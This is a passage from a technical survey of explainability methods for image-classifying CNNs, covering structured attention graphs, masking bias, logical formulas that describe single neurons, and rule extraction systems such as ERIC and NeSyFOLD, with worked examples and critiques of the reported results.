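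The graphs also helped students judge when they were likely to be right. With heatmaps, students were about equally confident in their correct and incorrect answers, but with graphs they were more confident in the correct ones. By Li's figures, students took about 70% longer with graphs than with heatmaps.

The researchers then recruited another 40 people to find out which parts of the design mattered. One group saw the graph but couldn't click to highlight nodes. The other could click but saw only the roots, without the smaller sets below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the complete version (p < 0.0001). The group without highlighting took longer, and the group without the lower nodes was faster.

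Even without highlighting, people with the graph scored significantly higher than those with either heatmap. Li, however, reports that an earlier version without highlighting did not improve performance, although people spent 140% more time on it than with no explanation. They spent much of that time matching patches in the question to patches in the graph. Adding highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut response times by 30%. Much of the final result therefore depended on software that did the matching for them.

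### What the students could look up

The questions closely matched what the graph displays. Students had to compare the network's confidence in two partly covered copies of a photograph, and the graph, unlike a heatmap, listed that confidence for other partly covered copies of the same photograph. The study shows that people can use the graph to work out the effect of new combinations of regions, but it doesn't show that they could predict how the network would classify a different photograph of a goldfinch.

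The choice of photographs also favoured the graphs. Li says the task used images with multiple explanations, which are a minority by most of the counts above. On an image with only one sufficient region, a heatmap might do nearly as well. The ablation is a fairer comparison here, because people who saw only the roots also had several explanations and could click to highlight them. They still did worse than people with the complete graph, so the confidences of the smaller sets were useful, although those are also the numbers closest to the answers.

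Engineering students are probably more comfortable with graphs than most people, and ten photographs are a small sample. Li acknowledges that small studies raise suspicions of cherry-picking and recommends following them with larger ones, as in drug trials. But Li notes that computer science rarely rewards researchers for testing existing methods. No replication of this study appears to have been published. Chockler and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people value having several explanations, although it measured accuracy, confidence and response time, not preference.

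### When covering a patch adds evidence

The method has to replace each patch it removes from an image with something else. Shitole and colleagues used black in their main experiments and softened the edges of the visible regions. The toy network from the first section shows how blacking out patches can go wrong. The network scores a post that fills the three right-hand columns from top to bottom 3 for "post" and 1 for "banner". Blacking out the bottom two rows makes the picture identical to the original banner, so the network's answer changes to "banner". The black patches remove part of the post, but they also create the lower edge that the network uses to recognise a banner.

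Real networks have the same problem. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's wrong predictions had little to do with the original object. Its prediction often changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant regions first.

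A minimal sufficient explanation often leaves about 80% of the image covered in black, so a set of patches that passes the test does so despite the covering. The greater danger is that sets fail because of the black areas, which would make explanations look larger or rarer than they are. Shitole and colleagues found signs of this. When they replaced the black with a heavily blurred version of the image, more images had a sufficient set of any given size. The drops in confidence between nodes are also ambiguous, because deleting a patch both removes evidence and adds a black area. The study's questions also used covered images, so the students were predicting the network's behaviour on pictures unlike those it was trained to classify.

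One remedy is to retrain the network on partly covered images, but then the explanation describes a different network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and add a simple correction to its outputs, trained to make the predictions for covered images match those for the originals. On brain scans, this improved two common methods of scoring image regions. They did not test it on structured attention graphs.

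Sufficient regions can also be meaningless to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that CNNs trained on small photographs could be at least 99% confident when less than 5% of the pixels were visible and those pixels showed no recognisable object. Coarse patches rule out such scattered sets of pixels, but a patch that shows a wing may still be sufficient because of some faint pattern in it, so a reader can't tell from the graph whether the network recognised the wing.

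### Sufficient regions after 2021

Later researchers have mostly identified sufficient regions without building a graph of them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classification. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a classifier together with masks that show regions sufficient for its predictions, and cautions that such masks do not show everything that contributed to a prediction.

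In the most direct successor, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) try to extend the explanations from one image to a whole class. They start with a small number of images in which people have labelled parts such as "head" and "wing", then transfer the labels to similar images by matching the network's internal responses. This turns each sufficient set into a conjunction of named parts. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly selects the conjunction that covers the most images of the class not yet covered. The result is again a disjunction of conjunctions, but its literals refer to named parts instead of image patches.

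The transferred labels were correct for about 84% of image segments on average over 158 classes, so some of the rules will name the wrong parts. Rathore and Tadepalli also point out that the same rule may hold for several classes. "Head and wing", for instance, could be sufficient for both a bee-eater and an albatross, because the network distinguishes them by how their heads and wings look. A person who knew only the rule could not predict which of the two species the network would choose. Rathore and Tadepalli say they developed their shorter rules partly because structured attention graphs take time to understand, but they did not test whether people understand the rules faster.

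## Logical formulas for single neurons

The formula behind a structured attention graph applies to only one photograph. Researchers also write formulas for single filters, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", to describe what makes a filter respond in any photograph. Papers on this subject usually call a filter a neuron or a unit. A formula of this kind doesn't explain a classification by itself, but explanations that use filters as nodes or literals depend on having names for those filters.

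### Finding one concept for a filter

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of filters. They merged several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, with about 1,200 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark exact regions of pixels. The method names a filter as follows:

1. It runs every image through the network and records the filter's feature maps.
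2. It sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's responses exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold.
4. It computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and each concept's pixels over the whole collection, and picks the concept with the highest value.

Bau and colleagues count the filter as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. The activation threshold rules out high IoUs for common concepts, so 0.04 is less lenient than it seems. If a filter is active on 0.5% of all pixels and water covers 5% of them, the IoU for "water" can't exceed 0.1, even if the filter responds only to water. CNN2DT names the features in its decision tree in much the same way, as do some systems that turn filters into logic programs.

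It made sense to name single filters because concepts lined up with them better than with random mixtures of filters. To test this, the researchers replaced the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep CNN, with 256 random mixtures that carried the same information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

They also asked raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether a label described most of 15 image regions that strongly activated a filter. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only filters for which raters had already accepted a human label (194 of the 256 in the last layer), so they leave out the filters that are hardest to name.

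### Combining concepts into a formula

A single concept describes a polysemantic filter poorly and can be too narrow or too broad for other filters. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the threshold and the IoU but searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Suppose a filter is active in 20 cells across a small collection of images. People have labelled 30 cells "water" and 10 others "river". They have also labelled 40 cells "blue", including 14 of the water cells and 4 of the river cells.

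| Formula | Cells that satisfy it | Active cells among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 30 | 12 | 12/38 = 0.32 |
| river | 10 | 5 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| blue | 40 | 2 | 2/58 = 0.03 |
| water OR river | 40 | 17 | 17/43 = 0.40 |
| water AND NOT blue | 16 | 11 | 11/25 = 0.44 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 22 | 16 | 16/26 = 0.62 |

"Blue" on its own is almost useless as a label for this filter, but "water AND NOT blue" scores higher than "water" because it excludes 13 water cells where the filter is inactive and only one where the filter is active.

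There are far too many formulas to test every one, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, like the one that finds patches for a structured attention graph. Their search adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten best formulas in each round.

They applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Beyond ten concepts, the gains were small. For one filter, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12, and one of ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluded football fields and railings. The filter evidently detects sports grounds in general, which the label "bullring" alone does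 not show.

Mu and Andreas examined 128 filters by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. A reader can't always tell from the formula alone which kind a filter is. The filter with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, though the three objects seem unrelated. Of the 88 meaningful filters, 28 had formulas like this, with no obvious connection between the words.

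### Using formulas to mislead the network

A formula that correctly describes a filter should help people predict how the network will respond to an altered image. Mu and Andreas tested this by hand. The filters they studied feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a filter and a class shows how much the filter contributes. They looked for a filter that contributed strongly to a class but had a suspicious formula, then edited a photograph to activate or deactivate the filter.

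A filter for water that is not blue was one of the main contributors to the prediction "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". The same edit also caused errors in several networks outside the analysis, which suggests that the bias came from the training photographs. Another filter contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not in every network.

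This is better evidence than a high IoU because the formulas led to correct predictions about the network's output, but a few handmade examples can't show how often such predictions succeed. The edits' success also depended on size and position. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was very small, but a similar attempt to turn "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable. The researchers made these predictions themselves, and they also knew the weights.

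Mu and Andreas warn that a formula doesn't prove that a filter causes a decision, nor does a concept's absence from it prove that the network ignores that concept. A concept nobody has labelled can't appear in a formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) aims to loosen the restriction to a fixed list of concepts, but it still searches for the formula with the highest IoU.

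### Formulas for weak activations

The formulas so far describe only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses, although the network also uses weaker ones. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide all of a filter's nonzero responses into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm and search for a separate formula of three concepts for each range. They estimate the highest IoU that each candidate formula could have and skip the unpromising ones, which cuts the time for one formula from over an hour to less than two minutes.

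| Range of responses | Average IoU | Share of filters with an "unspecialised" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the highest IoU were the least informative. They described the weakest responses, for which the search usually returned something like "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kinds of formulas for untrained networks and therefore call them unspecialised. Weak responses and common colours both cover large areas, so they overlap a lot by chance. If two random regions each cover half of the pixels, they share about a quarter of the pixels and together cover about three quarters, which gives an IoU of about 0.33.

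IoU values are therefore hard to compare across ranges, and a high value doesn't show that a filter has learned anything. La Rosa and colleagues add that longer formulas can inflate the IoU, and they recommend several further measures, including the share of a label's pixels on which the filter is active.

The middle and upper ranges were more revealing. One filter responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. The researchers inspected 128 filters and counted a filter as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest responses. The researchers caution that these judgements are subjective. Describing all five ranges also means reading 15 concepts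 per filter, because each formula has three.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. In the water example, a search that kept only one candidate per round would choose "water", then "water AND NOT blue", and finally "(water AND NOT blue) OR river", with an IoU of 16/30, or 0.53. It would miss the best formula, whose IoU is 0.62, because it would already have dropped "water OR river".

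*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents the first practical algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid this mistake. For each unfinished formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that the formula could reach if extended. It always extends the candidate with the highest upper limit and discards any whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far. The upper limit is never too low, so the algorithm can't discard the best formula. The guarantee holds for a given list of concepts, a maximum length and formulas built by adding one concept at a time.

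The algorithm keeps the limits tight by counting pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. Adding "OR river" to "water" adds every pixel labeled only "river", so the number of these pixels is known exactly. Only the pixels with several labels require an estimate. With the Broden labels and formulas of up to three concepts, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per filter, roughly the same as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that testing every formula would take about 400 million hours.

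They found that beam search returned a different formula from the optimal algorithm for 9% of the filters in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For those filters, the optimal algorithm raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Some of the differing formulas had the same IoU.

But formulas with only a small difference in IoU can differ in meaning. For one filter, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink". Only the first implies that the filter ignores sinks that aren't white. In another case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that the filter responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but no image in the collection contained both a ball pit and a dining room, so nothing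 supported that exception. The optimal algorithm applied the exception only to flowers.

Even the optimal formulas overlap poorly with the filters' responses. This suggests that the main limitations are the available concepts and the threshold, which a better search can do little to fix.

### Labels from an ontology

Concept induction replaces the overlap of regions with logical reasoning about whole images. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a residual network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and highways. They analysed the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near the output. Each neuron produces one number per image, unlike a filter, which produces a feature map.

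For each neuron, the images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation are positive examples, and those that produce at most 20% are negative examples. The method also uses an ontology, a formal collection of classes and the relations between them. This one contains about two million classes from Wikipedia, arranged in a hierarchy. Each image is linked to these classes through the objects that people have labelled in it. A program then searches for a class expression that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. The expressions use description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and reasoning about their members. One result was "footboard ⊓ chain", which is true of images that contain both a footboard and a chain.

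The program ranks expressions by coverage:

coverage = (positive examples it includes + negative examples it excludes)/(all examples)

Suppose a neuron has 40 positive and 960 negative examples. An expression that is true of no image still excludes every negative example, so its coverage is 960/1,000, or 0.96. The labels that Dalal and colleagues report all have a coverage of at least 0.96, but this is weak evidence of their quality when negative examples far outnumber positive ones.

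The researchers therefore tested each label on new photographs from Google Images. They used 80% of the photographs for confirmation, and confirmed a label if at least 80% of those activated the neuron. Many labels failed. "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new photographs activated its neuron. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990, but only 5.7% of the new photographs activated its neuron.

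Labels for 20 of the 64 neurons passed. Dalal and colleagues used the remaining photographs to compare each neuron's responses to its own label with its responses to all other labels. They applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) for 19 of the 20 neurons, all except the one labelled "building".

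A neuron can show a significant difference and still respond to many photographs for other labels. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" was fairly selective, responding to 88.7% of crosswalk photographs and 28.9% of the others. But the neuron labelled "central reservation" responded to 95.5% of its photographs and 85.0% of the others. The rule for confirming a label doesn't use the percentage for other photographs. It is also unclear how strong a response had to be to count. The tables define activation as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the median responses to unrelated photographs are too low for that and fit better with counting any response above zero.

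Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other sources of labels for the same neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses a model trained on images and text to match a neuron's responses with common English words. GPT-4 produced labels from lists of the objects in the positive and negative images. Concept induction produced 19 different confirmed labels, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and five for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 had confirmed labels for the most neurons (27, of which 25 were statistically significant), but it often gave several neurons the same broad label, such as "living room".

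Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another collection of scenes and another network, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and all but three of these ("cars", "plant" and "field") passed the Mann–Whitney test. Sen Sarma and colleagues compare the 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier study, but 19 was the number of different labels. The comparable figure for the new study is 24, since six neurons shared "snowy mountain" and three other labels appeared twice.

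The replication makes it less likely that the original result depended on one network or collection. Both studies tested neurons, but neither tested people reading the labels. In the second study, one confirmed label for a neuron in a scene-classification network was "broccoli, cheese". The neuron may respond to food or kitchens more generally, and a person who took the label literally would probably predict the neuron's behaviour badly.

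### What people have judged

In most human evaluations of neuron labels, as in the one by Bau and colleagues, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a label fits them. CLIP-Dissect used ten images per neuron, three raters and a five-point scale, and found that on average people agreed with its labels. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), raters scored the labels from several methods in the same way and then chose the best.

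Logical formulas matched human descriptions very poorly in one comparison. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) asked people to describe in their own words what the image regions that most activated a neuron had in common. It used their answers to train MILAN, which writes such descriptions automatically, and then measured how similar each method's labels were to the human descriptions. Across four networks, the similarity scores were 0.01 to 0.03 for logical formulas, 0.21 to 0.25 for single concepts from Network Dissection and 0.31 to 0.38 for MILAN.

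The gap between formulas and single concepts exists partly because the version of Network Dissection in this test had a larger vocabulary of concepts. The measure may also penalise a string of ANDs and ORs for not sounding like a human description, even if a reader could understand it.

A label can also match human descriptions without being accurate. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from each label and checked whether they activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. MILAN's labels did little better than chance in most of the networks tested, partly because an image generator can't do much with phrases such as "white areas". Kopf and colleagues also object that the most activating images don't represent a neuron's overall behaviour. If a neuron responds only to Dalmatians, its top images all show dogs, and raters will accept the label "dog" even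 though most dogs don't activate it.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* to avoid this problem. Raters marked which images contained a concept, including images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's response across all images. They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, and the best method's average correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rater errors may have lowered this figure, but it suggests that one concept is usually a poor predictor of how a neuron responds over its whole range.

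### Are longer formulas easier or harder to use?

Oikarinen and colleagues state that complex explanations are usually more accurate but harder to understand. They did not test whether people find them harder to understand, because their raters saw only single concepts. They compared longer explanations automatically, using a model to judge which concepts were present. On a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.14 for formulas of three concepts and 0.15 for clustered explanations with 15 concepts. A reader of the longer formulas would therefore have to remember many more concepts for only slightly more information about the neuron. Weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" reached 0.29 with between four and five concepts on average.

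Longer formulas describe filters more precisely, but they also make it harder to apply what one has learned about one filter to another, because fewer filters share a formula. In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, 42% of the single concepts belonged to only one filter. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were.

How easy a formula is to understand depends on its concepts and operators as well as its length. The ten-concept formula for sports grounds is easy to remember because most of its terms suggest the same idea, whereas "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is much shorter but makes little sense without pictures. Exceptions probably make a formula harder to read than alternatives do, since a reader has to work out which part of the formula each NOT applies to, as with the flowers and the ball pit. La Rosa and Gilpin assume that long formulas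 would not help users and note that most researchers stop at three concepts. Mu and Andreas analysed formulas of ten concepts but displayed formulas of three beside their misleading images.

No published experiment appears to have varied a formula's length and measured how well people could then predict a filter's response. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a large study in which people predicted whether new images would strongly activate a neuron, but the participants learned from example images and saw no labels or formulas.

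## Logic programs built from filters

A formula such as "water AND NOT blue" describes what makes one filter respond, but not which class the network then chooses. A logic program links filters to classes through if-then rules. The conditions are statements about filters, such as "filter 12 is active", and the conclusions are classes. A computer can run the rules on new images, so researchers can measure the program's fidelity to the network. Some also use the program as a classifier in place of the network's final layers.

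### How ERIC turns feature maps into rules

Townsend and colleagues at Fujitsu's European laboratory designed ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) for any trained CNN with standard convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. ERIC starts at a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last one, and approximates everything after it with rules.

It first reduces each feature map to true or false. It measures the map by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its cells, and compares this with the filter's average over the *n* training images:

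θ = (‖*A*₁‖ + ‖*A*₂‖ + … + ‖*A*ₙ‖)/*n*

The filter is active in image *i* if ‖*A*ᵢ‖ > θ, and inactive otherwise.

Suppose a small network sorts road scenes into three classes. Its last convolutional layer has four filters, each named after the images that activate it most. The table gives invented norms for eight training images.

| Image | Trees | Grass | People | Walls | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
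| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | forest road |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | forest road |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | desert road |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | desert road |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 | street |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | street |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 6 | street |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | forest road |
| Threshold θ | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |

Image 7 is a street lined with trees, so the filters for trees, people and walls are all active. Image 8 is a forest road with a stone wall.

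ERIC then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these true-or-false values, using an algorithm similar to C4.5, a standard tree learner. At each node, the algorithm picks the filter that leaves the classes least mixed. Here it can start with trees, although walls would do equally well. It then divides the images with trees by people and the others by walls. Each path through the tree becomes a rule:

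- trees ∧ people → street
- trees ∧ ¬people → forest road
- ¬trees ∧ walls → street
- ¬trees ∧ ¬walls → desert road

With thousands of images, the images in a leaf rarely all belong to one class, so each leaf takes the majority class. Two leaves below the same node can therefore have the same class. If the tree had produced both "trees ∧ grass → forest road" and "trees ∧ ¬grass → forest road", ERIC would merge them into "trees → forest road".

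ERIC can also start at an earlier layer. One set of rules then determines which filters in the next layer are active, another does the same for the layer after that, and the last gives the class. A filter in these later layers counts as inactive unless a rule makes it active.

### Programs for road scenes

Townsend and colleagues trained the VGG-16 network on every combination of three out of five kinds of road scene. They then extracted programs from its last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. These are four of the ten results:

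| Classes | Network's test accuracy | Program's test accuracy | Rules | Filters used | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 33 | 127 |
| Desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 | 50 | 171 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 48 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 47 | 181 |

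In the third row, the program is almost as accurate as the network, but the two may have misclassified different images. With error rates of 18.5% and 18.6%, they could agree on as few as 62.9% of the images. Townsend and colleagues plotted average fidelity but did not list it for each combination.

Programs that covered several layers were less accurate, and their size grew exponentially with the number of layers, even though the researchers had made the tree learner stop earlier. Decompositional methods usually have these problems.

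The researchers named 11 filters by looking at the ten training images that activated each one most. Some were easy to name, such as those for crowds, walls and bends in the road. They called one "grey" for lack of a better name, and another "TreesMisc" because its images had no obvious common feature beyond trees. With these names, one rule becomes "crowd ∧ ¬grass → street" and another becomes "¬tree trunk ∧ ¬tree tops ∧ ¬TreesMisc ∧ grass → desert road".

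Townsend and colleagues point out that inferring a desert from grass without trees, which people would not normally do, is reasonable for a network that has only ever seen deserts, forests and streets. The rule also explains why both the network and the program misclassified one forest road as a desert road. The picture showed grass beside the road and only a few trees, evidently too few to activate the tree filters. A reader could easily miss this explanation, because "¬tree tops" seems to mean that the picture contains no tree tops, when it only means that the filter's response was no higher than average.

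In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) made filters easier to name by combining the feature maps of the ten images that activated each filter most. The combined map can show, for example, that a filter usually responds around the right eye. This only works if the same feature is in roughly the same place in every image, so they used faces and chest X-rays taken from the front. In classifying faces as male or female, rules with at most three conditions were 87.3% accurate, compared with 93.0% for the network, and matched the network's answers on 91.1% of the images. For COVID-19, the X-rays of patients came from one collection and those of healthy people from another, so the network could have learned features that distinguish the collections rather than signs of the disease. Ngan and colleagues acknowledge this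 risk and argue that the extracted rules help reveal such features.

### Default rules and exceptions in NeSyFOLD

ERIC's programs had well over 100 conditions for only three classes. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) produces shorter programs with a different rule learner, FOLD-SE-M. It learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies, as in "a bird flies unless it is a penguin".

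With the true-or-false values from the toy network, FOLD-SE-M could produce this program:

```
street(X) :- walls(X), not ab1(X).
forest(X) :- trees(X).
desert(X) :- grass(X).
ab1(X)    :- trees(X), not people(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "ab" is short for "abnormal". To find the first rule, the algorithm looks for a condition true of many streets and few other images. "Walls" is true of all three streets and one forest road. A setting called *ratio* limits how many false matches the algorithm may accept for each correct one. The algorithm then swaps the roles of the examples and looks for something true of the forest road but not of the streets. It finds trees without people, which becomes the exception ab1. A second setting, *tail*, sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover, so that rare cases don't each get their own rule.

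The result is an answer set program, a kind of logic program whose solutions are consistent sets of statements. "Not people" is true if nothing in the program or the image's list of active filters makes "people" true. The program is stratified, meaning no statement depends on its own negation, so it has exactly one solution for each image.

Unlike the rules from ERIC in the toy example, these rules depend on their order. The computer starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Image 7 has trees, so "forest if trees" would give the wrong class on its own, but the program stops earlier, at the rule for streets. The program has six conditions and the ERIC version has eight, partly because the program leaves out conditions that the reader has to supply from the rules above.

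Another program, s(CASP), can print a justification for each answer. For image 7, it would say roughly that the image is a street because "walls" is true and ab1 is not, and that ab1 is not true because "people" is true. Padalkar and colleagues argue that a large program is therefore less of a problem for an expert checking a single prediction. The justification is exact if the program has replaced the network's final layers, since it then lists the conditions that produced the answer. If the original network still makes the decisions, the justification's accuracy depends on the program's fidelity to the network.

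### Automatic names for filters

NeSyFOLD also names the filters automatically. For each filter in the program, it takes the ten images with the highest norms and compares the objects people have outlined in them with the region where the filter responds. The paper calls its measure intersection over union, but the formula divides the overlap by the filter's region alone. A filter that responds only to a small patch of wall can therefore score highly for "wall".

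A filter's name includes every concept whose score is within a set margin of the highest score. With a margin of 0.1, a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers is named "cabinets1_door1". The numbers distinguish the filter from others with similar names.

Padalkar and colleagues themselves checked the names. In images that the program had classified correctly, they looked at the region where each relevant filter responded and counted the filter's name as correct if they could see at least one of its concepts there. Wider margins gave better results by this standard, but mainly because a name with more concepts has more chances to be right. "Cabinets1_door1" would pass even if the filter responded only to doors, and a reader would not know which of the two it detects.

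### How NeSyFOLD compares with ERIC

Across seven sets of images, NeSyFOLD's programs averaged 120 conditions and ERIC's averaged 211. NeSyFOLD's average fidelity was 78% and ERIC's was 70%, but ERIC's fidelity average leaves out two of the easier sets, for which nobody had published a figure. On the five sets with fidelity figures for both systems, NeSyFOLD averaged 73% and ERIC 70%.

Another weakness of the accuracy comparison is that Padalkar and colleagues copied ERIC's results from earlier papers instead of running it on their own networks, because its code is proprietary. For desert roads, driveways and highways, NeSyFOLD's program was 79% accurate and ERIC's was 75%. But NeSyFOLD also started from a more accurate network (89%, compared with 83.6% for ERIC), so it lost 10 points relative to its network while ERIC lost 8.6. The difference in size is much clearer, since NeSyFOLD's program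 for these classes had 60 conditions and ERIC's had 176.

Both systems did badly with more classes. For ten kinds of room, such as offices and hotel rooms, NeSyFOLD matched the network on 46% of the images and ERIC matched it on 39%. Programs that give a different answer from the network on more than half of the images can't explain much about it, however readable they are.

### Training filters to be either on or off

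Much of the loss comes from binarisation, which discards the strength of each response. One remedy is to train the network to depend less on that strength.

*Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) proposes such a method. During training, it adds up each filter's responses to the images of a class. The *K* filters with the highest totals become the "elite" for that class, and any other filter incurs a penalty when it responds to an image of the class. The penalty is the filter's response multiplied by its total and divided by the total of the weakest elite filter, so it is heaviest for filters that nearly became elite. For example, if *K* is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8, their responses are multiplied by 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.1 to give the penalties.

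On three kinds of road scene, this reduced the number of extracted rules from 56 to 36 and the number of different filters in them from 44 to 12. Fidelity rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, and the network became slightly more accurate. On six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the images unexplained. When Padalkar, Wang and Gupta retrained their networks with Elite BackProp, the average NeSyFOLD program also shrank, from 120 conditions to 36, and fidelity rose by two percentage points.

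Grouping similar filters can also shorten a program. A variant of NeSyFOLD compares feature maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern, even if one is twice as strong. Each condition then refers to a group of filters instead of a single one.

Elite BackProp concentrates each class in a few filters but doesn't push their responses towards two distinct values. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, added a loss that does. It works as follows:

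1. It assigns a few filters to each class, usually five, or 20 when there are many classes. For an image of that class, these filters have a target of 1 and all others a target of 0.
2. It computes the norm of each feature map and subtracts the filter's threshold, which is 0.6 times the filter's mean norm plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
3. It converts the result into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).
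4. It penalises the difference between this value *s* and the target *t* with the cross-entropy −[*t* log *s* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *s*)], averaged over all filters and images.

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 4. A norm of 4.2 gives σ(0.2) = 0.55, and a norm of 6 gives σ(2) = 0.88. Both round to 1, but if the target is 1, the loss is 0.60 for the first and 0.13 for the second. Training therefore pushes the norm away from the threshold. Near the threshold, a small change in the image could switch the filter from true to false. The total loss is the usual classification loss plus five times this loss.

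The next table shows the fidelity of the programs and, after the comma, the total number of conditions. The last column uses the best of the five training strategies in the 2025 paper.

| Images | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | NeSyFOLD with the 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 | 98%, 5 |
| 3 kinds of room | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 | 95%, 7 |
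| Desert road, forest road, street | not reported, 127 | 94%, 26 | 92%, 7 | 97%, 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | not reported, 176 | 83%, 60 | 82%, 23 | 89%, 18 |
| 5 kinds of room | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 | 75%, 8 |
| 10 kinds of room | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 | 63%, 29 |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 | 95%, 43 |

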